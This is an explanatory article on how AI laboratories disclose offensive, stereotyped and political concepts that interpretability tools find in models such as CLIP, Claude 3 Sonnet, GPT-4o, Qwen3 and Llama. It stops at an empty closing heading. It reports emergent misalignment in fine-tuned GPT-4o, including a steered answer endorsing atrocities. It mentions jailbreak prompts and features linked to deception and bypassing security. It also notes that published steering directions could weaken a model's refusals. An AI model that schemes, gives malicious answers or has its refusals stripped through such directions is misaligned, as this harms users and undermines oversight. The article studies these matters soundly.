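# How AI Laboratories Disclose Offensive and Stereotyped Concepts Found Inside Their Models

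## What interpretability tools find inside a model, and what can be disclosed

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network, a very large collection of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training on text. Training produces internal patterns that track concepts such as slurs or Islam, even though no programmer writes rules defining them. Researchers now have tools to find some of these patterns, name them and switch them on.

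Researchers using interpretability tools have reported offensive or stereotyped concepts inside OpenAI's image model CLIP and inside Claude 3 Sonnet, alongside thousands of harmless ones, such as those for bridges, countries and errors in computer code. A laboratory that finds an offensive or stereotyped concept has to decide how much to publish, from a bare statement that the concept is there to a tool that lets anyone turn it on. A sensible decision depends on exactly what the laboratory has found.

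### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, and the final layer's numbers determine which token comes next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A neuron is a single unit of the network that computes one of these numbers.

Studying a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so no short label fits it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern spread over many neurons.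 The patterns overlap, but this does limited harm because only a few concepts are present at any moment.

A feature is one of these patterns, or more exactly a direction in the model's internal activity (a combination of neurons in fixed proportions) that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, from October 2023, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The idea is useful, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that in some models certain concepts do not correspond to directions.

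### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers do not know the directions in advance. To find them they train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the model under study. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the few values that remain. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, compute the value of feature $i$ for an activation $\mathbf{x}$ (in slightly simplified notation) as

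$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

and the reconstruction as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. $\mathbf{e}_i$ holds the weights with which the encoder tests for feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are constants, and $F$ is the number of features. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to keep the following quantity small, on average, over many activations:

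$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + f_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + f_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|)$$

The left-hand term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The right-hand term is a penalty that makes the autoencoder sparse. It grows when many features are active or when they are strongly active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In a toy example, the activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, A, B and C. The encoder uses each feature's direction as its weights and adds a constant of −1. The decoder's constant is zero.

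| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 × 3 + 0 × 4 − 1 = −4 | 0 |

Only A is active, so the decoder multiplies A's direction by 4 and returns (2.4, 3.2). The original activation was (3, 4). The difference, (0.6, 0.8), is the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the autoencoder has not captured.

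The error is large at full scale. The three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and whatever they left unexplained has no label. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Templeton and colleagues found that the model could list every London borough when asked, but they located features for only about 60% of them. The absence of a slur or stereotype from a laboratory's published feature list is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of it.

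A feature that looks like a clear match for racist language does not by itself prove that the model learned and uses that concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on networks with random settings, which had learned nothing, and in many cases got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

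### Top examples and the labels written from them

An autoencoder finds directions, called features, that are numbered but not named. To find out what feature 3,336,924 stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's value at every token, and sort the passages by that value. The passages with the highest values are the feature's top examples.

The passages displayed beside a feature come from whatever dataset the researchers chose. Templeton and colleagues used The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard public collections, rather than Anthropic's own training data. If a racist passage appears beside a Claude feature, then a person, not Claude, wrote it on the internet, and a researcher later fed it to the model. The display doesn't show whether the passage was also in Claude's training data.

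The choice of dataset can also change what a feature appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 of BERT, an older Google language model. The sentences asked about the meaning of songs in Quora questions, described dated historical events in Wikipedia, and showed people pulling documents and business cards out of cases and pockets in novels. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across their datasets, and directions picked at random looked just as meaningful as neurons. They studied neurons rather than autoencoder features, which researchers generally find cleaner, but the risk of relying on a single dataset applies to both.

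A second limitation of top examples, which matters more for offensive material, is that they show a feature at its extreme. The strongest activations of Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks and similar bridges. For the features related to hatred, Templeton and colleagues note that the strongest activations are often on racist screeds, whereas weaker ones can correspond to subtler discrimination. Weaker activations might just as well correspond to a news report about a hate crime. A reader who sees only twenty top-ranked passages therefore learns little about the ordinary text on which the feature is mostly active.

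With millions of features, no human team can read all the examples, so language models write the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the practice in May 2023, using GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or better on OpenAI's test of how well the explanation predicts the neuron's strongest activity. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper procedure for autoencoder features. They show a language model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and ask what the passages have in common. A second model then gets the description and a new mix of passages, and has to pick out those that activate the feature. Writing the labels costs about 200 US dollars per million features.

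A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone were concise and specific but missed much of the feature's range, while labels written from passages across the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful. The scores are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different random draws of passages from the same corpus. On three of four scoring methods, the ten or twenty best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict. They ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method and the labelling model, which would help readers interpret a label that mentions race. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating every such description as a hypothesis until someone has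 tested it.

### Steering and ablation

To go beyond correlation, researchers change a feature's value and watch the output. In steering, they set the value by hand. In the toy case above, suppose the highest value feature A ever reached is 4, and a researcher clamps it at twice that, 8. The decoder now gives (4.8, 6.4), the researcher adds back the unchanged error of (0.6, 0.8), and the model continues from (5.4, 7.2). In ablation, researchers set the value to zero, which leaves only the error, (0.6, 0.8). Any change in the output then shows what feature A was contributing.

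Steering shows what a feature can make the model do, while ablation shows whether the model was relying on the feature in a particular piece of text. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when its feature for the bridge was set to ten times the recorded maximum. Templeton and colleagues note that interesting steering results usually required values outside the range that the feature reached on real text, and that values around a hundred times the maximum typically produced nonsense. A hateful paragraph obtained by steering is good evidence about what the feature means but poor evidence about what users will see.

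### Slur detectors, stereotyped associations and sensitive categories

"The model contains racism" could describe any of three findings, and they support quite different conclusions.

A slur detector is a feature that becomes active when a slur appears. One of the Claude labels reads, in part, "Racist slurs and offensive language targeting ethnic/racial groups". Such a feature implies that the model distinguishes slurs from other words, but not that it will use them unprompted, let alone that it holds any view about the people they target. A model without that ability would be worse at moderating comments and at refusing to write abuse. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a request for instructions to make methamphetamine and estimated which features pushed the model towards the word "cannot". The strongest contributor was a general harm feature that is active on drugs, card theft, violence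 and slurs.

Training experiments also suggest that a model with a clear internal concept of hate speech need not be a more hateful model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of small language models trained on clean web text mixed with increasing shares of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. Models trained on more 4chan text detected toxic language better, and their activations separated toxic from harmless sentences more cleanly. Without intervention, they also wrote more toxic text. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan data wrote less toxic text than the model trained only on clean text, although the benefit shrank at the highest shares. The models were small and the measure of toxicity was narrow, so the result does not justify training on just any data.

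A stereotyped association is an internal link between a social group and a trait. Another Claude label reads "References to Muslims and Islam being associated with terrorism and extremism". The label fits passages that make, report or condemn the association, and a feature active on all three might only represent the fact that the stereotype exists. It would be more worrying if a neutral sentence about a Muslim applicant also activated the feature and this changed what the model wrote next. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from top examples alone. They would have to measure the feature on neutral text about Muslims and then ablate it to see whether the model's output changes. Of the three findings, this one bears most directly on unfair treatment, and it is also the most uncertain when judged by its label alone.

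A sensitive category is a personal characteristic that law or ethics protects, such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. A feature that activates on mentions of Judaism or wheelchair users is not offensive in itself. Answering questions about kosher cooking or building access requires something like it, and it does not imply a hostile association. But it does imply that later stages of the computation can use the information, which could affect a judgement that ought to ignore it. A feature that infers religion or ethnicity from a name or postcode would also raise a privacy question, even if every passage that activates it were polite.

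### Five levels of disclosure

A laboratory with such findings can publish any of five things, in rising order of detail.

1. The existence of the features. A sentence in a paper states that the model has features related to slurs or stereotypes. Readers learn the fact and have no means of checking it.
2. The feature labels. Readers can see which groups and which claims are involved, and can ask about gaps. They still depend on the accuracy of a description that a language model probably wrote.
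3. The top examples. Readers can now judge whether a label fits, at the price of reading the slurs. The authors of the Claude paper kept such examples out of their main text for this reason.
4. The directions. These are the decoder's numbers, and they are useful only to someone who can run the model and alter its activations. Outsiders cannot do that with Claude, but they can with an open-weight model, meaning one whose internal settings anyone may download. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, announced a release of this sort for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.
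5. A tool for steering. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* accompanied a web page, opened in September 2024, where visitors could adjust the features of Meta's model Llama 3 without writing any code.

More detailed disclosure is not always more dangerous. A company that hosts a steering tool can filter it and shut it down, but nobody can recall a file of directions after other people have downloaded it. Goodfire removed many harmful features from its steering tool before launch and has since retired the tool.

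Laboratories can also soften a disclosure without dropping to a lower level. A content note warns readers that disturbing material follows. Redaction masks the offending words. Access on request withholds material from the public but gives it to researchers who apply, which Goodfire offered for the features it had removed. Findings could also go outside research papers, in a datasheet, which records how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it, or in a model card, which reports a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Laboratories publish a longer version of the model card, called a system card, with major models.

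Transparency, reputation and the risk of misuse all bear on how much to disclose. Transparency favours more detail, because outsiders can correct a wrong label only if they can see the passages behind it, and can test for unfair treatment only if they can intervene on the feature. Reputation often favours less. If a company publishes a label about racist claims, people may conclude that its model is racist, while a competitor that never looked for such features has nothing to explain. The risk of misuse depends heavily on what is disclosed. A label gives a would-be abuser almost no help, but a direction in an open-weight model gives them a way to push the model towards hateful text and perhaps to weaken its refusals. He and colleagues used selected features to make Qwen3 models refuse requests, and reversing that adjustment could make a model refuse less. But someone with an open-weight model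 can already retrain it or write a hostile prompt, so the risk to weigh is whatever the published direction adds to those methods.

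## Research papers that reported offensive or stereotyped concepts

In March 2021 OpenAI published a study of its image model CLIP that reached four of the five levels of disclosure. Readers learned that the model had offensive concepts, how the researchers labelled them and which images activated them. OpenAI also released the weights (the internal settings) of the version it studied, so anyone could alter the neurons. Three years later Anthropic's researchers were more guarded about Claude 3 Sonnet. Both teams found that their model associated Islam with terrorism, for example, but OpenAI discussed this in the body of its article, while Anthropic listed it in an appendix.

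### CLIP

CLIP learns to match images from the internet with their captions. One half of the model processes images and the other processes text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons near the end of the image half in four versions of CLIP, concentrating on a mid-sized version called RN50x4. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most and generated an artificial image designed to activate it strongly. Because CLIP can read words in pictures, they also fed it pictures of English words and noted which ones each neuron responded to. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, a much higher share than is normal for single neurons in a language model.

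Many of CLIP's neurons are innocuous. One responds to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, and to the written word "spider". The most offensive case was neuron 1257, which OpenAI reported in its announcement of the research. The neuron was active for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and OpenAI compared this to earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considered unacceptable. The announcement gave no figure for how often this overlap led CLIP to mislabel a photograph. The finding shows a risk of that error, but CLIP's answer depends on many neurons at once, and others may separate the two groups of images.

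Goh and colleagues found other neurons, including one for immigration that also responded to Latin America and one that linked terrorism to the Middle East. They call such links "Americentric or even racist". They also describe a "terrorism/Islam" neuron, which responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror" and to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim".

To check that the link did not come from a misreading of one neuron, the researchers compared activity across the whole layer. They recorded the activations for a picture of each word, subtracted the average over pictures of 10,000 English words, and measured the cosine similarity between the results:

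$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The value is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest value the researchers observed for any word that did not contain "terror".

Without subtracting the average activations, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" is about 0.98, but this is little evidence of an association because every picture of black text on a white background produces much the same activity. For example, if a model had two neurons and two words gave the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity would be 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The similarity of 0.52 between "Terrorism" and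 "Muslim" after subtraction is real evidence of an association, but only for printed words. The effect on a photograph of a Muslim person would need a separate test.

The work on emotions came closer to showing how CLIP uses such neurons. The researchers worked out which image neurons contributed most to a match with phrases such as "I feel pressured". The neurons for "accepted" included one for LGBT symbols, those for "confident" included one for overweight people, and those for "pressured" included one for Asian culture. The researchers then artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion word they displayed while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the word improved. This is causal evidence, but it covers only the top neuron for each word, which may not be the sensitive one.

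Goh and colleagues also list neurons closely related to age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parental status. The neuron for sexual orientation responds to the Pride flag, rainbows and words such as "LGBT", but the researchers see no evidence that CLIP infers anyone's orientation from their face. They call the sensitive neurons a warning sign, partly because these might point to biases that nobody is watching for, such as a model treating parents differently because a child's drawing is visible in the background. But they do not treat the list as proof of prejudice. They suggest that even CLIP's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

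"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reported that every version of CLIP it examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. In RN50x4, images related to black and gay rights pushed that neuron's activity well below zero. The original sample contained only four such images, so the researchers also tested the top ten image search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", and found the same effect.

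#### The East Africa neuron

One case study shows how misleading a label can be when it is based only on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. The researchers studied what they call the East Africa neuron, although their plot's caption identifies it as the one that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the name of a West African country. They divided the neuron's range of activity into bands and drew images from each band. A person then sorted more than 400 of these images into categories without knowing how active the neuron had been. The results give an estimate of how likely an image is to belong to a category at a given level of activity.

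At the highest levels, the images showed flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium levels, which are much more common, the images mostly related to ethnicity. The researchers suggest that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a place, while a person's apparent ethnicity is present in every picture of people but is only weak evidence.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 images activate the neuron strongly, and most of them show flags or place names. Another 100,000 activate it moderately, and 70% of those are mainly about ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would label it a neuron for African countries, even though at least 70,000 of the 101,000 images, or 69%, concern ethnicity, a category that discrimination law protects. A laboratory that published only that label would unintentionally hide the neuron's response to ethnicity.

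Goh and colleagues also looked at two other Africa neurons. They suspected interesting differences between the two but wrote that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the subtleties, which is a practical reason to let other people see the evidence.

#### Notices and release

The article's sections on people, emotions and regions each open with a content note. Each note calls the discussion "descriptive and frank about what the model learned from the internet", states that the authors do not endorse it, and warns that it may disturb some readers. The note on regions also mentions prejudice, stereotypes and colonialism.

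OpenAI then gave readers the material to check the researchers' choices. It added every neuron of RN50x4 to OpenAI Microscope, its online catalogue of neurons, with the artificial images and the top examples for each one. It also released the weights of RN50x4 and of another version, RN101. The company said it shared this material because interpretability tools might help people find harmful associations before they caused trouble. OpenAI had not decided "if and how" to release the larger versions of CLIP, and hoped that outside study of the smaller ones would inform the decision.

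### Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" (May 2024) examined Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product, in the exact version that customers were using. The researchers withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, for what they describe as both safety and competitive reasons. They left the offensive examples out of the main paper because they thought such offensive material was unnecessary there, not for either of those reasons.

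The main text instead discusses a feature for awareness of gender bias, which is active on passages about topics such as the share of women among nurses or dental hygienists. The researchers clamped the feature on and asked Claude to continue a sentence about a nurse. The model favoured female pronouns and began to discuss how women had historically dominated the profession. This example is mild, and a feature for noticing bias is different from a biased feature. Someone who read only the main text would learn that hateful features exist but would not see an example of one.

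The appendix is much blunter, listing 23 features under headings for bias and misinformation, for toxicity, hate and abuse, and for politics. Besides the labels for racist slurs and for Muslims and terrorism, these include "Racist claims about crime", "Derogatory slurs, especially those targeting sexual orientation and gender identity" and a feature for associating certain traits and roles with men or women. Claude wrote most of the labels. The list follows a warning that the examples come from open-source datasets, "some of which include hateful content and descriptions of violence". Readers have to open the examples to see them, so they don't come across slurs there by accident while reading about the method.

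The researchers made one exception and did not link to the examples for the general harm feature that pushed Claude towards refusing to explain how to make methamphetamine, citing "rather unpleasant content". That reason seems weak, because an appendix lists features for slurs and racist hatred. One appendix entry has a very similar description but also mentions the sexual exploitation of minors. If it is the same feature, that content would be a stronger reason not to link to the examples.

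*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes an experiment in which researchers set a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum recorded activation. Claude then alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. The paper quotes some of the self-criticism, in which the model called itself "a deplorable bot", but omits the abuse. The researchers found the response unnerving, partly because it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

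Templeton and colleagues warn that this result does not mean Claude would write racist things in normal operation, and they describe the experiment as forcing the model to do something it had been trained to resist. The value they used supports that description, because it was 20 times the maximum, while they typically experimented with values between −10 and 10 times the maximum.

In its summary of the research for non-specialists, Anthropic named gender discrimination and racist claims about crime among the forms of bias for which it had found features, although it could have left these examples in an appendix. Using a feature for flattery as an example, Anthropic explained that a feature's presence shows what Claude could do rather than what it will do. The page also contains some advertising, including a claim that Claude's safety profile was the best in the industry.

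### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI's next case came from research into why fine-tuning can make a model malicious. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. When the examples contain insecure computer code or bad advice on car repair, GPT-4o can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined what changes inside the model when it happens.

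They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. Then they ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the change in each feature's average activity:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the model with each one to see which made its answers malicious. After adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, they were left with ten features. The one with the greatest effect was tenth in the original ranking, and they named it the "toxic persona".

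The evidence that this feature matters is stronger than the evidence for any single hateful feature in Claude. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down reduced such answers in models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activity also gave an early warning, because it had already risen when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

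The feature also responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character without morals. When one such jailbreak and one harmless prompt are picked at random, the feature's peak activity is higher on the jailbreak about 96% of the time. This supports the researchers' reading of the feature as a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than as a belief the model holds. A model trained on a lot of fiction has many such characters to draw on.

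Wang and colleagues handled the offensive material in almost the opposite way from Templeton and colleagues. They put a one-line warning about potentially offensive text above the title and printed top examples in an appendix. The examples came from two public collections, one of web pages and one of chatbot conversations, not from GPT-4o's training data. The conversations include a racist joke about Muslims and black people, and a user's request to make offensive material worse. The appendix also shows the steered model's answers, including one about changing history that proposed enslaving and killing more of the native population of North America.

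This feature's label, "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", mentions no race, religion or sex, so a reader who saw only the label would not know that racist jokes were among the strongest examples. The labels for Claude's features do name the groups, but a reader has to click to see the text. The word "toxic" is also imprecise, because the feature was strongly active on text that quotes sexism in order to condemn it. One of the top web passages is a news report about an Australian award that ridicules sexist remarks by public figures.

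The OpenAI paper hypothesizes that the feature arose because the model learned such characters from its original training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this idea on four open-weight models. They found features that could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the text most closely connected with those features. The search returned recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits OpenAI's explanation and suggests that filtering out slurs alone would not remove such a character from a model.

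### Political features in other developers' models

In the papers on CLIP, Claude and GPT-4o, a company described its own model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from other developers. Thomas Jiralerspong did the work as an Anthropic Fellow, a participant in the company's research programme, and Trenton Bricken works at Anthropic. The paper's findings concern political loyalty rather than slurs or stereotypes about minorities, but it is a rare example of people at one laboratory writing about a rival's model.

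An ordinary sparse autoencoder works on one model. A crosscoder is a similar network that learns a single set of features for two models at once, which makes it possible to ask what one has and the other lacks. The standard design is biased towards features that both models share, because training rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the features into three groups, one for each model and one shared. For model A, the reconstruction uses only A's own features and the shared ones:

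$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{A} = \sum_{i \,\in\, A\text{ only}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{A} \;+\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{shared}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{A}$$

The formula for model B is the same, with B's own features in place of A's. A feature in A's private group cannot help reconstruct B, so nothing in training pulls it towards the shared group.

The researchers then checked whether a supposedly private feature was really exclusive to one model. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the feature, and steered both models with that feature. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted this rating from 6, so a score of 5 means the feature's effect did not transfer at all.

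A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It answered more truthfully when the feature was turned down and produced something like propaganda when it was turned up. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is superior to other countries. All of these features scored 5. A second comparison found another feature for alignment with the party in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, and a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright.

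Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most features in the private groups do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and that they used automatically written labels to pick out potentially concerning ones before testing them. A private feature shows only that the other model has no directly equivalent direction for the concept, which it may still represent in some other way. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. The researchers also mention features related to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and to conflicts with Native Americans. These looked clear from their top examples but had no consistent effect when steered, so a paper that relied on labels alone might have given them the same weight as the other findings.

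### System cards in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was also reporting interpretability results in its system cards. Anthropic used the features in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mainly to investigate whether the model was deceiving people or breaking rules. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card's methods, lists features for strategic manipulation, security bypass, avoiding suspicion, and guilt and shame over wrongdoing. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 also reported features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested.

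None of these examples involves a race, religion or other social group. Anthropic may still have found such features, and the cards may even contain some, since a few examples cannot represent a document of more than two hundred pages. But the examples do show that the examinations were meant to catch deception. A team that chooses its concepts in advance for that purpose is unlikely to come across a stereotype about disabled people, however carefully it works.

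### Are laboratories franker about rivals?

Researchers reported a feature for American exceptionalism in both Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The label for Claude's feature describes a kind of text, while Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the crosscoder research, describes Llama's feature as a control on the model's behaviour.

| Model | Published wording | Without steering | Feature turned up | Feature turned down |
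|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | "Phrases expressing American exceptionalism" (Templeton and colleagues) | No result given | No result given | No result given |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Controls a "tendency to generate assertions of US superiority" (Anthropic) | Balanced answer | Strong claims of American superiority | No notable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | Controls "pro-government censorship and propaganda" (Anthropic) | Refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square | Pro-government statements | More truthful answer |

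The strong wording about Qwen is well supported, since the model refused the question without any steering and turning the feature down removed the refusal. The wording about Llama overstates the evidence, because Llama's ordinary answer was balanced and suppressing the feature changed nothing notable. The experiment shows that Llama can produce such claims under steering, not that it tends to. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2024, when it explained that a feature for flattery meant only that Claude could flatter.

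The post also claims more than the paper does. It presents the party-alignment feature as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss, but Jiralerspong and Bricken write that earlier research had led them to expect the ideological features, and that the one they had not anticipated was the copyright feature in OpenAI's model. Claude also rated how far each steered answer agreed with Chinese party or American exceptionalist views. A rival could reasonably ask for a second judge, though Claude's role doesn't prove the ratings were biased.

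Still, these examples do not amount to a general rule. OpenAI's researchers called associations in their own model "racist", and the company itself announced the gorilla neuron. Anthropic published the label "Racist claims about crime" for a feature in Claude. It also reported mixed results from steering bias-related features in its own model, since steering a feature that seemed to concern gender bias could affect age bias too. The post on rivals' models acknowledges that the research cannot establish whether developers trained these behaviours deliberately or the models picked them up from their data.

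Access to model weights explains part of the pattern. Anthropic notes that all interpretability research by its Fellows uses open-source models, and that it had not yet applied the new method to frontier models. Its staff can download and examine Qwen and Llama, but Alibaba and Meta cannot do the same with Claude. Whatever the developers' motives, competitors can study open-weight models and publish what they find, while a company with a closed model decides what others learn about it.

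### What the papers cannot show

A laboratory that found a damaging feature and did not report it would leave the same public record as one that never looked. The number of offensive features reported in a paper is therefore a poor measure of how offensive the model is.

The methods also filter the findings before anyone decides what to publish. Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect, so they mostly searched with prompts about topics that interested them. Wang and colleagues reported ten features out of 2.1 million, chosen for their effect on malicious behaviour. A feature that made GPT-4o slightly less generous towards job applicants with Muslim names would probably have dropped out at the first step of that selection, because the bias would not show up in questions about ruling the world.

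OpenAI Microscope reduced the problem for one model, RN50x4, by letting anyone look up neurons that the article had not mentioned. But even a complete catalogue of neurons would not show everything a model can recognise. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one.

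## Public feature browsers and downloadable tools

Researchers choose which features to describe in a paper, and they have normally read the examples they print. Public tools expose features that nobody has examined. OpenAI Microscope did this for the neurons of one CLIP model, and later releases have been much larger. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's models. Multiplying the reported widths by the layer counts gives a total of about 37 million features. At one minute per feature, one person would need roughly 300 working years to review them all.

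It is hard to write a content note for passages that nobody has seen. A tool's publisher can put a general warning on the front page or filter the features automatically, but a filter that relies on machine-written labels will make mistakes where the labels are wrong.

### OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI opened a website where anyone could browse features from GPT-4 and the older GPT-2 and read passages on which each feature was active. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024), which announced the website, explains that researchers had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and that many of these were still difficult to interpret.

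In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a notice from the viewer. According to the notice, only 65,536 features were available, and the passages came from The Pile instead of OpenAI's internal training data. The public could therefore see about 0.4% of the largest autoencoder's features. Neither the notice Willison quotes nor OpenAI's announcement contains a warning about offensive text. One of the passages printed in the announcement, for a feature about human flaws, includes a mild swear word in full.

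The viewer also had a button that opened a random feature. Willison's favourite find seemed to mix divine approval, conversations with a doctor about medication and reports sent to the Admiralty. The same button could take a visitor to a page of abuse, whereas readers of Anthropic's appendix see a label first.

The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), reports features for profanity and for sexual content involving children. The researchers found these in an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 131,072 features, not in GPT-4. They did not need to read through labels to do it. They wrote a prompt, chose some next words that would show the behaviour and some that would not, and scored each feature by how much it favoured the first group. With one word of each kind, the score for feature $i$ is

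$$s_i = f_i \times \frac{\partial (z_{+} - z_{-})}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's value, and $z_{+}$ and $z_{-}$ are the model's raw scores for the two words. Suppose the words are an obscenity and a polite alternative. If a feature has a value of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the obscenity's lead over the polite word, the feature scores 1.5. A feature with a value of 10 but no effect on that lead scores zero. The researchers then inspected the highest-scoring features. When they clamped the profanity feature to negative values, GPT-2 swore much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

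The large number of unexamined features offers little protection, because anyone who can run both the model and its autoencoder can find a relevant feature quickly. OpenAI made this possible for GPT-2 by releasing a full suite of autoencoders and the code to use them, but it released only the viewer for GPT-4.

### What Goodfire removed

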